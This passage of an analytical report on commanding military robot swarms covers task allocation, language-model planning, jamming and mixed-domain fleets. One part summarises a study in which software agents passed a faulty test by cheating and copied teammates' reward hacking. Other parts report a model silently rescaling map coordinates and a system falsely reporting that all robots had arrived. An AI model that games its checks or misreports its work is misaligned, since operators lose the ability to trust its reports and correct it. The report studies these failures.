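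That takes more messages, and the bidders need current prices. If a message goes missing, two drones may both fly to the bridge. A robot with a faulty position estimate can bid too low and win a task it can't reach.

Finding the best plan becomes much harder when each robot has several stops, because how much each stop adds to the trip depends on the robot's other stops. Designers often settle for a greedy method. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) uses one in simulated reconnaissance flights by one to five drones. The software starts with the farthest stop and assigns each stop to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that stop added.

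Average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five. The results fit a formula of 332 + 174/*N* seconds for *N* drones, so even an unlimited number would be only about one and a half times as fast as a single drone, because every drone has to fly to the search area and back. Sending a hundred drones on a job suited to five would therefore gain little, although a larger area would leave more work to share.

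### What changes between ten robots and a hundred

A group of *n* robots has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The robots in any pair might collide, interfere with each other's radios or claim the same task. Rules that involve only neighbours keep most of these problems manageable. If each of the hundred robots exchanges messages with six others, the network has 300 links. But the neighbours change as the robots move, so the software must still handle any pair that meets.

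Failures also become routine as the swarm grows. If each robot independently has a 1% chance of failing in an hour, the chance that at least one of n robots fails is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten robots and 63% for a hundred. A swarm of a hundred would lose one robot an hour on average, not counting losses to enemy action.

The effect of a failure depends on how the swarm is organised. If one robot carries the only planner and has no successor, there is a 1% chance each hour that the other 99 robots lose their direction. With ten squad leaders who take orders directly from a person, there is about a 10% chance each hour of losing at least one leader, but each loss strands only nine robots. The average number of stranded robots is about the same. A hierarchy makes failures smaller but more frequent, which is usually better in war because an enemy will look for the one robot that matters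 most.

Robots that run the same software may also fail together. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that digital controls in nuclear plants have the same weakness. The established defence is to use different designs. This supports Roke's case for mixed squads, but only if the software differs as well as the vehicles.

### What tests, proofs and limits can guarantee

Suppose two ground robots meet in a doorway. Each has a rule to back up, wait two seconds and try again, so they keep meeting indefinitely. Each would pass any test run on it alone. The launch-site jams at Fort Campbell were a larger version of the same problem.

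Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules each robot follows produce the behaviour of the group. A force therefore has to test the whole group at roughly the size and spacing it plans to use.

Simulation makes it practical to repeat a mission thousands of times. To be 95% confident that a swarm fails in fewer than one mission in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those simulated, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

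**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a model of the system always has some property, such as never sending two robots through the same gap. One method checks every state the system can reach. If each robot has ten possible states, ten robots have ten billion combinations and a hundred robots have 10¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer can check one by one.

Some proofs avoid this by covering any number of robots. The proof for the averaging rule is one example, and it holds as long as the network stays connected and every robot follows the rule. A robot with a stuck sensor does not follow the rule, so the guarantee no longer applies.

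**Run-time limits** apply during the mission. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, well-tested program monitors a more complicated one and takes over when the robot gets too close to a limit. GURU, from the American company MSBAI, extends this architecture to a hierarchy of software agents. Learned models propose actions, a separate set of rules can veto them, and validated software makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the hierarchy has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

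When the US Air Force tested 103 small Perdix drones that chose their own paths, its planners at first wanted a flight plan for each one. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, they had to get used to specifying only a "box" of airspace for the drones to stay within.

A limit of this kind guarantees only what the robot can measure. A drone can check that it is inside the box if its navigation works, but it can't tell from its own sensors whether four others are about to strike the same lorry. Robots can also stay within their limits and still fail at the task, like the two that are safe but stuck in the doorway.

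### Language models as a planning layer

Auctions and movement rules need a list of tasks, but a commander gives orders in sentences. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 uses large language models to turn those orders into task lists. In UAV-CodeAgents, a 2025 system built by Sautenkov and colleagues, a model marked targets on a map. UAV-SwarmAgent also divides the targets among several drones.

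Most designs do not let the language model steer the robots directly. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses a small model only to turn speech into a structured order, and leaves the rest to conventional planning software. Its stated reasons are that large models running in the cloud respond too slowly and sometimes invent things. Sautenkov and colleagues found another danger when a model in a prototype rescaled the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route.

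*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two of the arrangements in simulation. A model either steered four drones by itself or commanded four other models that each flew one drone. The best commander, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 93% of missions, against 50% when it did all the steering. When it steered alone, it needed about seven seconds to produce a move for all four drones, so the fleet moved about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times with separate pilots.

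All nine off-the-shelf models did better as commanders, but their gains exaggerate the benefit of a hierarchy. The pilots were always copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so a weak model that became a commander also gained four better pilots. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 offers the fairest comparison because its pilots were copies of itself, and it improved from 53% to 77%. On two real drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six attempts at the hardest task. Park and colleagues could not fly four drones because their Wi-Fi signals interfered.

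Success rates are lower on broader tests. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at China's National University of Defense Technology, set 1,500 simulated tasks. Its best system completed 70% of all tasks and 54% of those that required coordination between drones. In many of the failures, only one drone or one target was wrong.

Even a low error rate in assigning tasks is a serious problem for large swarms. If a model has a 99% chance of giving each robot the right task, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole plan right 90% of the time for ten robots but only 37% of the time for a hundred.

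Stronger models may make fewer of these errors. In *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a small model trained for the test fell from 68% success with one robot to 11% with several, while GPT-6.1-Sol scored about 74% whether it controlled one robot or several. After interruptions, however, GPT-6.1-Sol properly resumed suspended work in only 57% of the cases the researchers could assess.

In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), 91.4% of orders led to a workable set of controls, but only 87.9% led to one that did what the order asked. About one workable result in 26 was therefore wrong, and these errors are harder to notice than a plan that fails outright.

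*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei et al., 2026) describes such errors in a simulated fleet of 20 robots. Three plans sent an extra robot to collect cargo already assigned to another. A request for a column produced a line abreast, and the software accepted the plan because its format was correct. In another run, the system reported "All agents arrived" while one robot was still at its starting point. A revised plan had dropped that robot from the list, so the software never checked its position.

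Models running on the researchers' own computer passed 70% to 87% of checks on written plans, but some checks were lenient. One counted the destinations without checking that they were the right places. All 18 simulated missions that Tuzov and colleagues selected for analysis succeeded, but two replaced runs that had stalled before a software fix, so the 18 are not a fair sample.

The commander also has to check what the drones send back. UAV-SwarmAgent found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the 11 failures, the model had placed no stop near the incident, and in the other six, a drone flew over the incident without reporting it. The drones sent back 37 pictures in a typical mission, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57% of the pictures showed the fire.

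Experiments with software agents suggest a further risk, that agents may copy each other's cheating, though the experiments involved no robots. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one set of trials, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

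Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. It is unknown whether cheating would spread in a similar way among models that plan for robots. If it did, agents could learn to send false reports of arrival after the system accepted one from another agent. Checking each robot's measured position would catch such reports.

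## Keeping contact with the robots under jamming

A commander can check each robot's position only while the robot's reports get through. An enemy will try to block these reports with electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an opponent's radio links and navigation signals. The damage depends on how much data the links must carry and on what the robots do once the links fail.

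### Three kinds of traffic

A swarm's radios carry orders from the commander, messages among the robots, and sensor data on its way back to people.

Orders need very little bandwidth. If a commander sends each of ten groups a 500-byte order every 100 seconds, the average is 400 bits a second. Messages among robots, such as positions and bids for tasks, are more frequent but short. A robot that broadcasts 50 bytes ten times a second uses 4 kilobits a second, and robots far enough apart can broadcast on the same frequency at the same time.

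A hundred robots each streaming video at 2 megabits a second need 200 megabits a second in total. If each robot instead sends a 200-byte status report every second, the total is 160 kilobits a second, or 1/1,250 as much. The robots therefore have to examine their own images and report only what they find, as the Raytheon BBN team's robots did with the printed markers at Fort Campbell.

The robots can still send an occasional picture. A 50-kilobyte still from each robot every ten minutes adds only 67 kilobits a second to the total. This would let a person look at a target before approving a strike. But the person sees only what the software picked out, so they can't spot a vehicle it missed.

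Short reports are also harder to jam. A transmitter of a given power can put 1,250 times as much energy into each bit of a status report as into each bit of video, so the report can get through noise that would block the video. *Eyewitness to war* describes a similar pattern at a Ukrainian drone workshop that Schwennesen's team visited in January 2026. Russian jamming had not broken the control links of Ukraine's small drones, but video was still an acute weakness.

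### What relays add and what they use up

In a relay, or mesh, network, radios pass messages along for one another, so a robot beyond the commander's radio range can stay in contact. Each transfer between radios is called a hop. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND, interviewed in *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026), compares a mesh to several bucket brigades standing side by side, whose members can also pass buckets to the next line.

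Suppose a message has to go through five relays in a row and each relay works 90% of the time. A single chain delivers the message 59% of the time, and three separate chains raise that to 93%. If every relay can also pass the message to any of the three at the next stage, delivery rises above 99%. This calculation assumes that relays fail independently, but a jammer that covers all three relays at one stage would still block the message.

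Russia uses such networks to steer long-range attack drones. The chain of relays starts at ground stations near the front or the border and continues through drones flying deeper into Ukraine. In September 2026 a jet-powered drone struck a business centre in Kyiv while a second one circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the signal and filming, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology. Russian operators can now control drones and receive their video at about 150 to 175 kilometres, roughly twice the range of a year earlier, according to a KI Insights study described in dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*.

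Each relay in a chain can add delay, so long chains suit fixed targets better than moving ones. Schwennesen reports that for small front-line drones, the difference between 20 and 100 milliseconds of delay can decide whether an attack succeeds. Relays alone also don't increase the number of robots each person can command. The Kyiv strike needed two drones so that a pilot could steer one.

Relaying also uses up radio capacity. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out how much each of *n* radios can send when they share a channel and pass on one another's messages. In outline:

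1. If a message has to travel a distance *L* and each radio has a range *r*, the message needs at least *L*/*r* hops.
2. During each hop, other radios near the receiver have to stay silent. The silenced area grows with *r*², so the number of hops that can take place at once is proportional to 1/*r*².
3. Dividing that number by the hops per message, and then among *n* radios, gives each radio a share proportional to 1/(*n* × *r*).
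4. A shorter range therefore increases every share, until the range is so short that some radios lose contact with the rest. For radios scattered at random, that happens at a range of about √(log *n* / *n*).
5. At that range, each radio's share of the capacity is proportional to

1 / √(*n* log *n*)

Going from 10 radios to 100 makes *n* log *n* 20 times as large, so each radio's share falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The whole network therefore carries only about 2.2 times as much traffic. These figures are rough for a network of ten because the formula describes a trend in large networks.

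Gupta and Kumar assumed that the radios stay still, that each sends to another chosen at random, and that a perfect scheduler knows every position and every demand. Robots move and have no such scheduler, which makes the real shares smaller. But the assumption about random destinations fits a swarm badly, and changing it matters more:

- If robots send only to nearby robots, each one's share need not fall at all as the swarm grows. Methods that rely on neighbours, such as flocking and local averaging, can therefore work at a hundred robots.
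- If every robot sends to one ground station, the station's receiver is the bottleneck and each share falls in proportion to the number of robots. A station that can take in 20 megabits a second can receive video from ten robots. With a hundred, each robot gets 200 kilobits a second, which is a tenth of what its video needs but 125 times what its status report needs.

Dividing the same band into several channels doesn't increase each robot's share of the capacity, because each channel is narrower. Adding spectrum increases the share in direct proportion. Directional radios also increase it because they disturb fewer neighbours, but Gupta and Kumar's upper limit applies to them too, and the share still falls as the network grows. Dedicated relays help surprisingly little. By Gupta and Kumar's formula, a hundred radios would need about 4,500 extra relays to make each share five times larger.

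Later theory is more encouraging. *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks*, by Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues, showed that better routing can remove the logarithm, so that going from 10 radios to 100 cuts each radio's throughput by a factor of 3.2 instead of 4.5. TU Berlin's *Capacity Scaling Laws for Large Networks* describes a 2007 result in which groups of radios transmit together like one large antenna, so total capacity can grow in proportion to the number of radios. To do this, moving robots would need to coordinate their transmissions very precisely while an enemy tried to disrupt them.

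### How an enemy attacks the links

Jamming means transmitting noise or a competing signal on the frequency that a receiver is using. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of distance. If a jammer and a control station transmit at equal power, a drone one kilometre from the jammer and ten kilometres from the station receives a jamming signal a hundred times as strong as the control signal.

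Deception, or spoofing, means sending a robot a false signal that it treats as real. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says his unit impersonated Russian drone operators. For a time, he says, it could order a drone to disconnect and reconnect, and the drone would drop its real operator, fail to find another and fall to the ground. Spoofers can also send false satellite-navigation signals, which lead a robot to the wrong place while its own data look normal, so any limit that depends on the robot measuring its position fails.

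Radio transmissions also reveal where the transmitter is. DroneXL (2026) reported that early in 2026 Ukraine monitored antenna emissions to locate relay stations in Belarus that were guiding Russian attack drones, and then eliminated the stations. Directing a hundred robots from a single busy ground station puts fewer crews in danger, but it gives an enemy one obvious place to look and makes that station a more valuable target.

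The contest between drones and jamming changes quickly. At one stage of the war, Russia "lost" 45% of its drones over two months to electronic warfare, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes jamming as increasingly ineffective against drones that trail a cable or steer by computer vision. Yet after Secret's unit set up a new jamming system, Russian drones began to avoid the unit's position. Jamming that no longer brings a drone down can still force it onto a longer route, which shortens its reach.

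### Which countermeasures suit a hundred robots

| Countermeasure | How it works | What happens with a hundred robots |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency changes | The radio switches channels to escape interference | Cheap for each robot and good for short messages, but all the robots share the band, and a jammer may flood the whole of it |
| Directional links | The antenna concentrates its signal on one receiver | Antennas have to track moving robots, so this suits a few relays or squad leaders |
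| Optical fibre | The robot unspools a cable that carries orders and video | No radio link to jam, but a hundred robots need a hundred cables, which can snag or cross |
| Satellite relay | The robot communicates through a satellite overhead | Long reach, but terminals add cost and weight, and one provider can cut off every robot |
| Visual navigation | The robot compares its camera view with a stored map | Each robot works alone and uses no radio capacity, but fog, darkness or a changed landscape can mislead many robots at once |

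Visual navigation scales best, but it only tells a robot where it is and doesn't restore contact with people. Changing frequencies scales well if the robots send reports instead of video. Hinote and Ryan say that hardened links add expense and weight, which makes them least practical on the cheap drones that would make up most of a swarm.

Fibre-optic cable is the most popular way to keep contact with small drones under jamming, but it is the least promising for swarms. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are fibre-controlled, up from about a fifth. Most of Russia's small attack drones also use fibre, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, while its heavier ones fly too far for a cable and rely on mesh radio. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300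 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. At that price, cable for a hundred one-way drones costs about $250,000. Fibre also maintains the video feed, but this is much less useful to one commander watching a hundred feeds than to a pilot flying a single drone.

Satellite relay has made both sides dependent on the decisions of SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Russia extended the range of its drones by fitting large numbers of them with Starlink terminals, according to *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals in early February 2026, and Russia turned to mesh radios.

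In October, Ukraine also had trouble, with speed restrictions on the military version of the service. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). A three-point drop may have other causes, and a slowdown is much less severe than an outage. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend combining satellite and ground links, and designing forces on the assumption that connections will often be poor.

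Crews near the front expect to lose satellite navigation. Schwennesen found that short-range drones often do without it because their pilots know the landscape. Larger drones may carry expensive antennas that filter out false signals, or use ground beacons, whose accuracy typically falls to tens of metres beyond ten kilometres. At Fort Campbell, the launch area was crowded even though position errors were only up to five metres. With errors of 30 metres, robots would need far more space unless they could detect one another directly.

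### When a swarm splits

Jamming often cuts off part of a swarm. For example, 60 robots might still be in contact with the commander while 40 are not, though the 40 can exchange messages with each other.

The two parts' maps soon disagree. A lorry that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour may be up to five kilometres from where a robot saw it ten minutes ago, which leaves an area of 79 square kilometres to search. A robot that treats the old position as current will search the wrong road or, worse, attack whatever is there now.

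Deciding which robots do which tasks is harder, because the 60 can't tell whether the other 40 are destroyed or only out of contact. If the 60 take over the missing robots' tasks, they may duplicate work the 40 are still doing, but if they don't, those tasks may go undone. Photographing a bridge twice wastes some battery, but a second strike could hit rescuers who arrived after the first. The sensible default is therefore to reassign reconnaissance tasks early and to reassign strikes late or not at all.

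Orders can also conflict. If jamming splits a hundred robots into groups of 60 and 40, and an order to call off an attack reaches only the larger group, 60 robots stop and 40 carry on. Each group may also pick a new leader by the same succession rule, which leaves two leaders when the groups meet again. Numbering the orders and giving each an expiry time lets robots discard old ones, if one person issues them all. A stricter rule would allow only a group with at least 51 of the original hundred robots to make certain decisions. The two groups then can't both make those decisions, but once the enemy has destroyed 50 robots, the survivors can't make them either.

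Sending stored data after reconnecting also takes time. If each of the 40 robots recorded a 200-byte report every second for ten minutes, together they hold 4.8 megabytes, which takes more than three minutes to send at 200 kilobits a second. They can save time by first sending a summary of finished tasks and recent sightings.

Each robot also needs a rule for what to do by itself when it loses contact:

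- **Return.** Some drones fly back to where they last had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, so that the drone turns back, sets out again and circles until its fuel runs out. If a hundred robots return together, they may also block the launch area.
- **Wait.** The robot stays close to its task and can resume quickly, but it uses up its battery and may be in view of the enemy.
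- **Continue.** Jamming doesn't stop the mission, but the robot acts on older and older information, and nobody can correct it.

An enemy can learn any fixed rule and exploit it. A robot could count interruptions in contact and stop turning back after the second or third, and different robots could follow different rules. Scouts might finish their search and then return, while armed robots hold fire and wait a few minutes. The commander would have to know which rule each robot was following. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell a swarm that had only lost contact from one that had malfunctioned.

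### What DARPA's CODE programme tested

DARPA's programme for this problem, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), ended in 2019. DARPA's *CODE* describes the original plan, in which aircraft would recommend joint actions and one supervisor would approve or reject them. The software was meant to run on existing aircraft and cope with low-bandwidth or broken links.

In 2018 DARPA tested CODE for three weeks on the ground and in the air at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A commander gave the aircraft objectives. They then had to navigate, search and attack targets protected by simulated air defences, including targets that appeared during the mission. Communications and GPS were unavailable for extended periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft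 kept to the intent of the plan "without live human direction".

The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs. DARPA's *In the Sky and on the Ground* (2019) reports that earlier aircraft each needed at least one operator and returned to their last programmed mission when they lost contact. But aircraft using CODE could still share information and divide up new targets after they lost contact with their operator.

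This is good evidence that a small team can keep working together after losing contact with its commander, but weaker evidence about a hundred robots in a real war. The largest test had 30 aircraft, 24 of them virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. Neither announcement reports how often the aircraft chose the right target, or compares their results with and without a working link.

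Larger tests since then have mostly left jamming out. Grosvenor and colleagues reported on simulated teams of 200 aircraft, which provide evidence about coordination but not about radio links under attack. DARPA is still looking for better methods. Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants autonomy that scales with fewer operators* describes two of its requests to industry, one for more computing aboard the robot without draining its battery and one for robots that form teams by themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues concluded from Ukraine's experience that, for now, communications and reliability problems make small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms.

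### Decisions that nobody can stop

Wong (2026), of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, writes that onboard guidance makes a strike drone immune to jamming of its operator's signal. But if the drone flies without a link, the operator can't call it off.

At 600 decisions an hour, the rate used earlier for a hundred robots, nobody can intervene in 150 decisions during a 15-minute loss of contact. If the robots need approval to attack, they will hold fire, so an enemy can stop the swarm's attacks by jamming it. Robots subject only to a veto will attack anyway, with nobody able to stop them. A veto is more useful in battle, but it raises the question of who is legally responsible for the attacks.

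Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones on 2 December 2026. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine was jamming both satellite navigation and the radio links to Russian operators, so the drones were choosing targets with onboard systems and striking almost at random. He said that drones of this type normally search for a target until they run out of fuel if they lose their link, but that Russia had used a different procedure that day. The attack killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged apartment buildings and the National Opera House, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

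Beskrestnov works for one side, and a scattered pattern of damage doesn't prove how each drone chose its target. If his account is right, the jamming protected the intended targets but led to damage nearby, because Russia had launched weapons over a populated city that would keep attacking without contact.

Commanders can reduce the danger by limiting what a robot may do while it is out of contact. An order might allow an attack on one type of radar, inside a marked area, for the next 20 minutes, after which the robot has to hold fire and come home. A shorter period leaves less time for civilians to move into the area, but it also means the enemy can jam for less time before the robot has to stop.

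## Mixing ground, air, sea and space robots in one fleet

Different types of robot travel very different distances before a 20-minute order expires. A quadcopter flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time, which may be most of what its battery allows. An underwater vehicle moving at 5 kilometres an hour covers less than two, and a satellite in low orbit travels about 9,000. The human attention these robots need varies just as widely, so a ratio of robots to people reached with one type of vehicle is a poor guide to a mixed fleet.

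### How the domains differ

The figures below are rough and describe common vehicles, not the extremes.

| Domain | Speed | Endurance | Obstacles | Links | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 5–40 km/h off road | Hours to a day | Everywhere, and hard to recognise | Radio, which hills and buildings block | Gets stuck or tips over |
| Air (small drones) | 40–100 km/h | 20 minutes to a few hours | Few above the treetops | Radio with a clear line of sight | Runs out of battery, falls in wind |
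| Sea surface | 10–70 km/h | Days to months | Other vessels, shallows, waves | Radio to the horizon, satellite beyond it | Engine fault far from any mechanic |
| Underwater | 2–10 km/h | Hours to months | Seabed, nets, wrecks | Sound, which is slow and carries little data | Loses its position or goes silent |
| Low orbit | About 27,000 km/h | Years | Satellites and debris, mostly tracked | Radio during a pass, or through other satellites | Electronics fail where nobody can repair them |

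Ground robots probably need the most help, because they have to judge every few metres whether the surface will bear their weight, while a drone above the treetops has open air in nearly every direction. Grass can hide a ditch, a puddle may be five centimetres or a metre deep, and rain can turn a firm track to mud within hours. A robot that misjudges the ground often stays stuck until somebody pulls it out, and it may block the vehicles behind it.

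U.S. military purchases reflect the fact that autonomous driving is harder in open country than on roads. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and the Army Launch Driverless Cars Prize Challenge* (2026) announces $30 million to bring consumer self-driving technology to the military's own fleet. Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast track self driving squad vehicle* (2025) reports that the Army has struggled to achieve full autonomy away from predictable roads. The Army planned to evaluate the three start-ups' software in May 2026, partly to learn how reliable commercial autonomy is, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*.

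In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, which are meant for air-defence missions. The contract is small, worth nearly $20 million (Williams, 2026, in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). The Pentagon scheduled a joint demonstration of ground robots, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October in North Dakota (Harper, 2026, in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*).

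Submerged vehicles are hard to contact because seawater absorbs most radio signals within metres. They usually communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply take over 13 seconds to cover ten kilometres each way. At one kilobit a second, a plausible rate over that distance, a 200-byte status report takes 1.6 seconds to send and a 50-kilobyte picture takes almost seven minutes. Twenty vehicles sharing the channel would need more than half a minute to send one status report each.

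Light carries far more data underwater than sound does, but only over short distances. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes a hypothetical attack in which one underwater vehicle receives an order by optical link and passes it to two others by sound. Underwater vehicles also can't receive satellite navigation signals unless they surface. If a vehicle's position estimate drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it will be off by 50 metres after ten kilometres. A submerged vehicle may seem to need very little attention because it has no practical way to alert its operator.

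A satellite's orbit determines when it can see a place. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, it circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays above an observer's horizon for at most 12 minutes per pass. The Earth turns about 24 degrees during each orbit, so the next pass may be low in the sky or miss the place. On average, one such satellite is above the horizon of a given place less than 4% of the time. Even if the passes of ten such satellites never overlapped, an average place would have none above its horizon about 64% of the time. Relaying an order through other satellites delivers it sooner, but the receiving satellite still cannot photograph the place until its orbit brings it into view.

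### A fleet of 100

Suppose a fleet has 50 ground robots, 40 aircraft and 10 satellites, and each type takes up the share of a person's time shown here. The shares are illustrative.

| Type | Number | Time each robot needs | People needed | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots | 50 | 10%, or 6 minutes an hour | 5.00 | 10 |
| Aircraft | 40 | 1%, or 36 seconds an hour | 0.40 | 100 |
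| Satellites | 10 | 0.1%, or 3.6 seconds an hour | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Whole fleet | 100 | | 5.41 | 18.5 |

Averaging the three ratios, weighted by the number of robots, gives 145 robots per person, nearly eight times the true figure. The correct method is to add up the people:

fleet ratio = total robots / sum of (robots of each type × share of a person's time each needs)

The ground robots account for 92% of the work. If the aircraft and satellites needed no attention at all, the ratio would rise only from 18.5 to 20 robots per person. Halving the attention each ground robot needs would raise it to 34. Adding 100 satellites would raise it to 36, but would not reduce the work of handling the ground robots.

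The fleet in this example needs eight people on duty to keep operators busy no more than 70% of the time, if each can handle every type of robot. With specialists it needs ten: eight for the ground robots, one for the aircraft and one for the satellites. Switching between types of robot would offset some of the saving of two people, because an operator who has just been studying a riverbank needs time to understand a satellite's orbit.

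The sum also treats the three types as if they worked separately. Northrop Grumman's mixed swarm at Fort Campbell was mostly limited to reconnaissance because its ground robots could not reliably enter buildings. The least capable robots can limit what a mixed fleet can do, even when the number of robots per person is high.

### What satellites can and can't show

Satellite constellations are the best existing example of a few people looking after many machines. SpaceX's Starlink has about 10,000 satellites, according to Scientific American, and the next largest constellation, OneWeb, has 654. Starlink's satellites autonomously avoid one another and other companies' satellites. They made about 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres in 2025, or one every 105 seconds on average and nearly 40 per satellite.

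Pizzuto and Ziegler (2024) use satellites per operator as a measure in their study of what automation could save over a constellation's lifetime. This ratio is the one to compare with a robot fleet's, but it is harder to find than the number of satellites. SpaceX reports close approaches and manoeuvres to the US communications regulator, but the number of controllers on duty can't be worked out from those counts.

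If a person spent 15 minutes deciding on each of the 40 manoeuvres a satellite makes a year, the decisions would take ten hours, or 0.11% of the year. One person on duty could then handle almost 900 satellites even if software made none of the decisions. This rough estimate leaves out warnings that turn out to need no manoeuvre and controllers' other work, such as repairs and software updates. Still, it suggests that the ratio is high largely because satellites rarely need a decision, and only partly because of clever software.

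A wrong decision about whether to move a satellite to avoid a collision can destroy it, and unnecessary manoeuvres use up its fuel. SpaceX still automates the decision, by setting a probability of collision above which the satellite moves. Many other organisations keep analysts on call around the clock, according to *Collision avoidance*, from DLR, the German space agency.

Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth, began with far fewer satellites per person. Its slides *How to effectively operate 100s of satellites* (Planet Labs, 2022) describe teams of two who checked the logs by hand each time a SkySat satellite made contact, day and night. The company later replaced much of this checking with automated scripts. The slides also list as a problem that new builds of satellite have different performance values. A temperature that is normal for one model may signal a fault in another, so mixing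 models adds work even when every vehicle is in the same domain.

Ground combat is much less predictable than the motion of satellites. Gravity determines nearly all of a satellite's motion, so software can calculate hours ahead where it will be and how close it will come to other objects. A ground robot can't calculate what is behind the next bend, and the ground changes when it rains or when thirty vehicles have driven over it. An opponent can also dig a ditch across the route overnight.

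The closest equivalent in orbit is another operator's satellite that moves unexpectedly. Starlink describes a close approach with so little warning that a manoeuvre might have come too late if it had needed human approval. The example serves Starlink's interests, because the company is promoting its own tracking system, but NASA also says that the time needed to plan manoeuvres limits how many satellites one person can manage. Starlink's remedy is for operators to share their satellites' planned paths frequently. An enemy won't do that, which is the main reason a ratio of a thousand satellites to one controller can't be carried over to a battlefield.

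### Passing a target from orbit to the ground

A mixed fleet is most useful when one robot can find something and another can deal with it. Each transfer is also a chance to lose track of what they are looking for. Suppose the task is to inspect a suspected missile launcher parked among lorries:

1. At 10:00 a satellite photographs the site. Software labels one vehicle as a launcher and calculates its position from the satellite's location and the direction of the camera.
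2. At 10:08 the nearest aircraft receives the position and the label. It reaches the site at 10:17 and looks for a match.
3. The aircraft follows the vehicle that fits best and sends its position to a ground robot two kilometres away.
4. The ground robot arrives at 10:25 and examines the vehicle with its own camera.

Timing errors can arise at the second step. A lorry photographed at 10:00 and driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 8.5 kilometres away by 10:17. If the message gives only the time it was sent, 10:08, the aircraft will allow for nine minutes of driving instead of 17 and search only 28% of the area where the lorry might be. Clocks also need to agree closely, because the satellite moves at 7.6 kilometres a second and an error of a hundredth of a second in the time of the photograph shifts the calculated position by 76 metres.

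Every vehicle in the chain adds position error. If the aircraft is one kilometre from the lorry and its camera points one degree off, the estimate is wrong by about 17 metres. A typical error of 10 metres in the ground robot's own position brings the combined error to about 20 metres, in a place where lorries may stand five metres apart. Maps cause subtler errors because some systems measure height from sea level and others from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, and the two can differ by tens of metres. For an aircraft looking down at a shallow angle of 20 degrees, a height error of 30 metres becomes a horizontal error of 82 metres.

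The identity of each object is the hardest information to keep consistent across the fleet. An aircraft looking for one lorry may find three similar ones, or follow the right one under a bridge and a different one out. If two aircraft report the same launcher under different numbers, the fleet sends two ground robots to it. Labels also look more certain as robots pass them on. If the satellite's software was 60% sure it had found a launcher, but its message contains only the word "launcher", the aircraft treats the label as certain. The aircraft's own report may then look like independent confirmation, although it was searching for a launcher because of the satellite's message.

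A better message would include the time of observation, the likely error in position, the confidence in the label and a small picture for comparison. The ground robot should also be able to report that what it found doesn't match. Even so, some cases will reach a person. If each of the 50 ground robots receives six handovers an hour and one in ten needs a minute of human attention, sorting them out takes half of one person's time. That is more than all the aircraft and satellites in the example need by themselves.

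### Common messages and software from several makers

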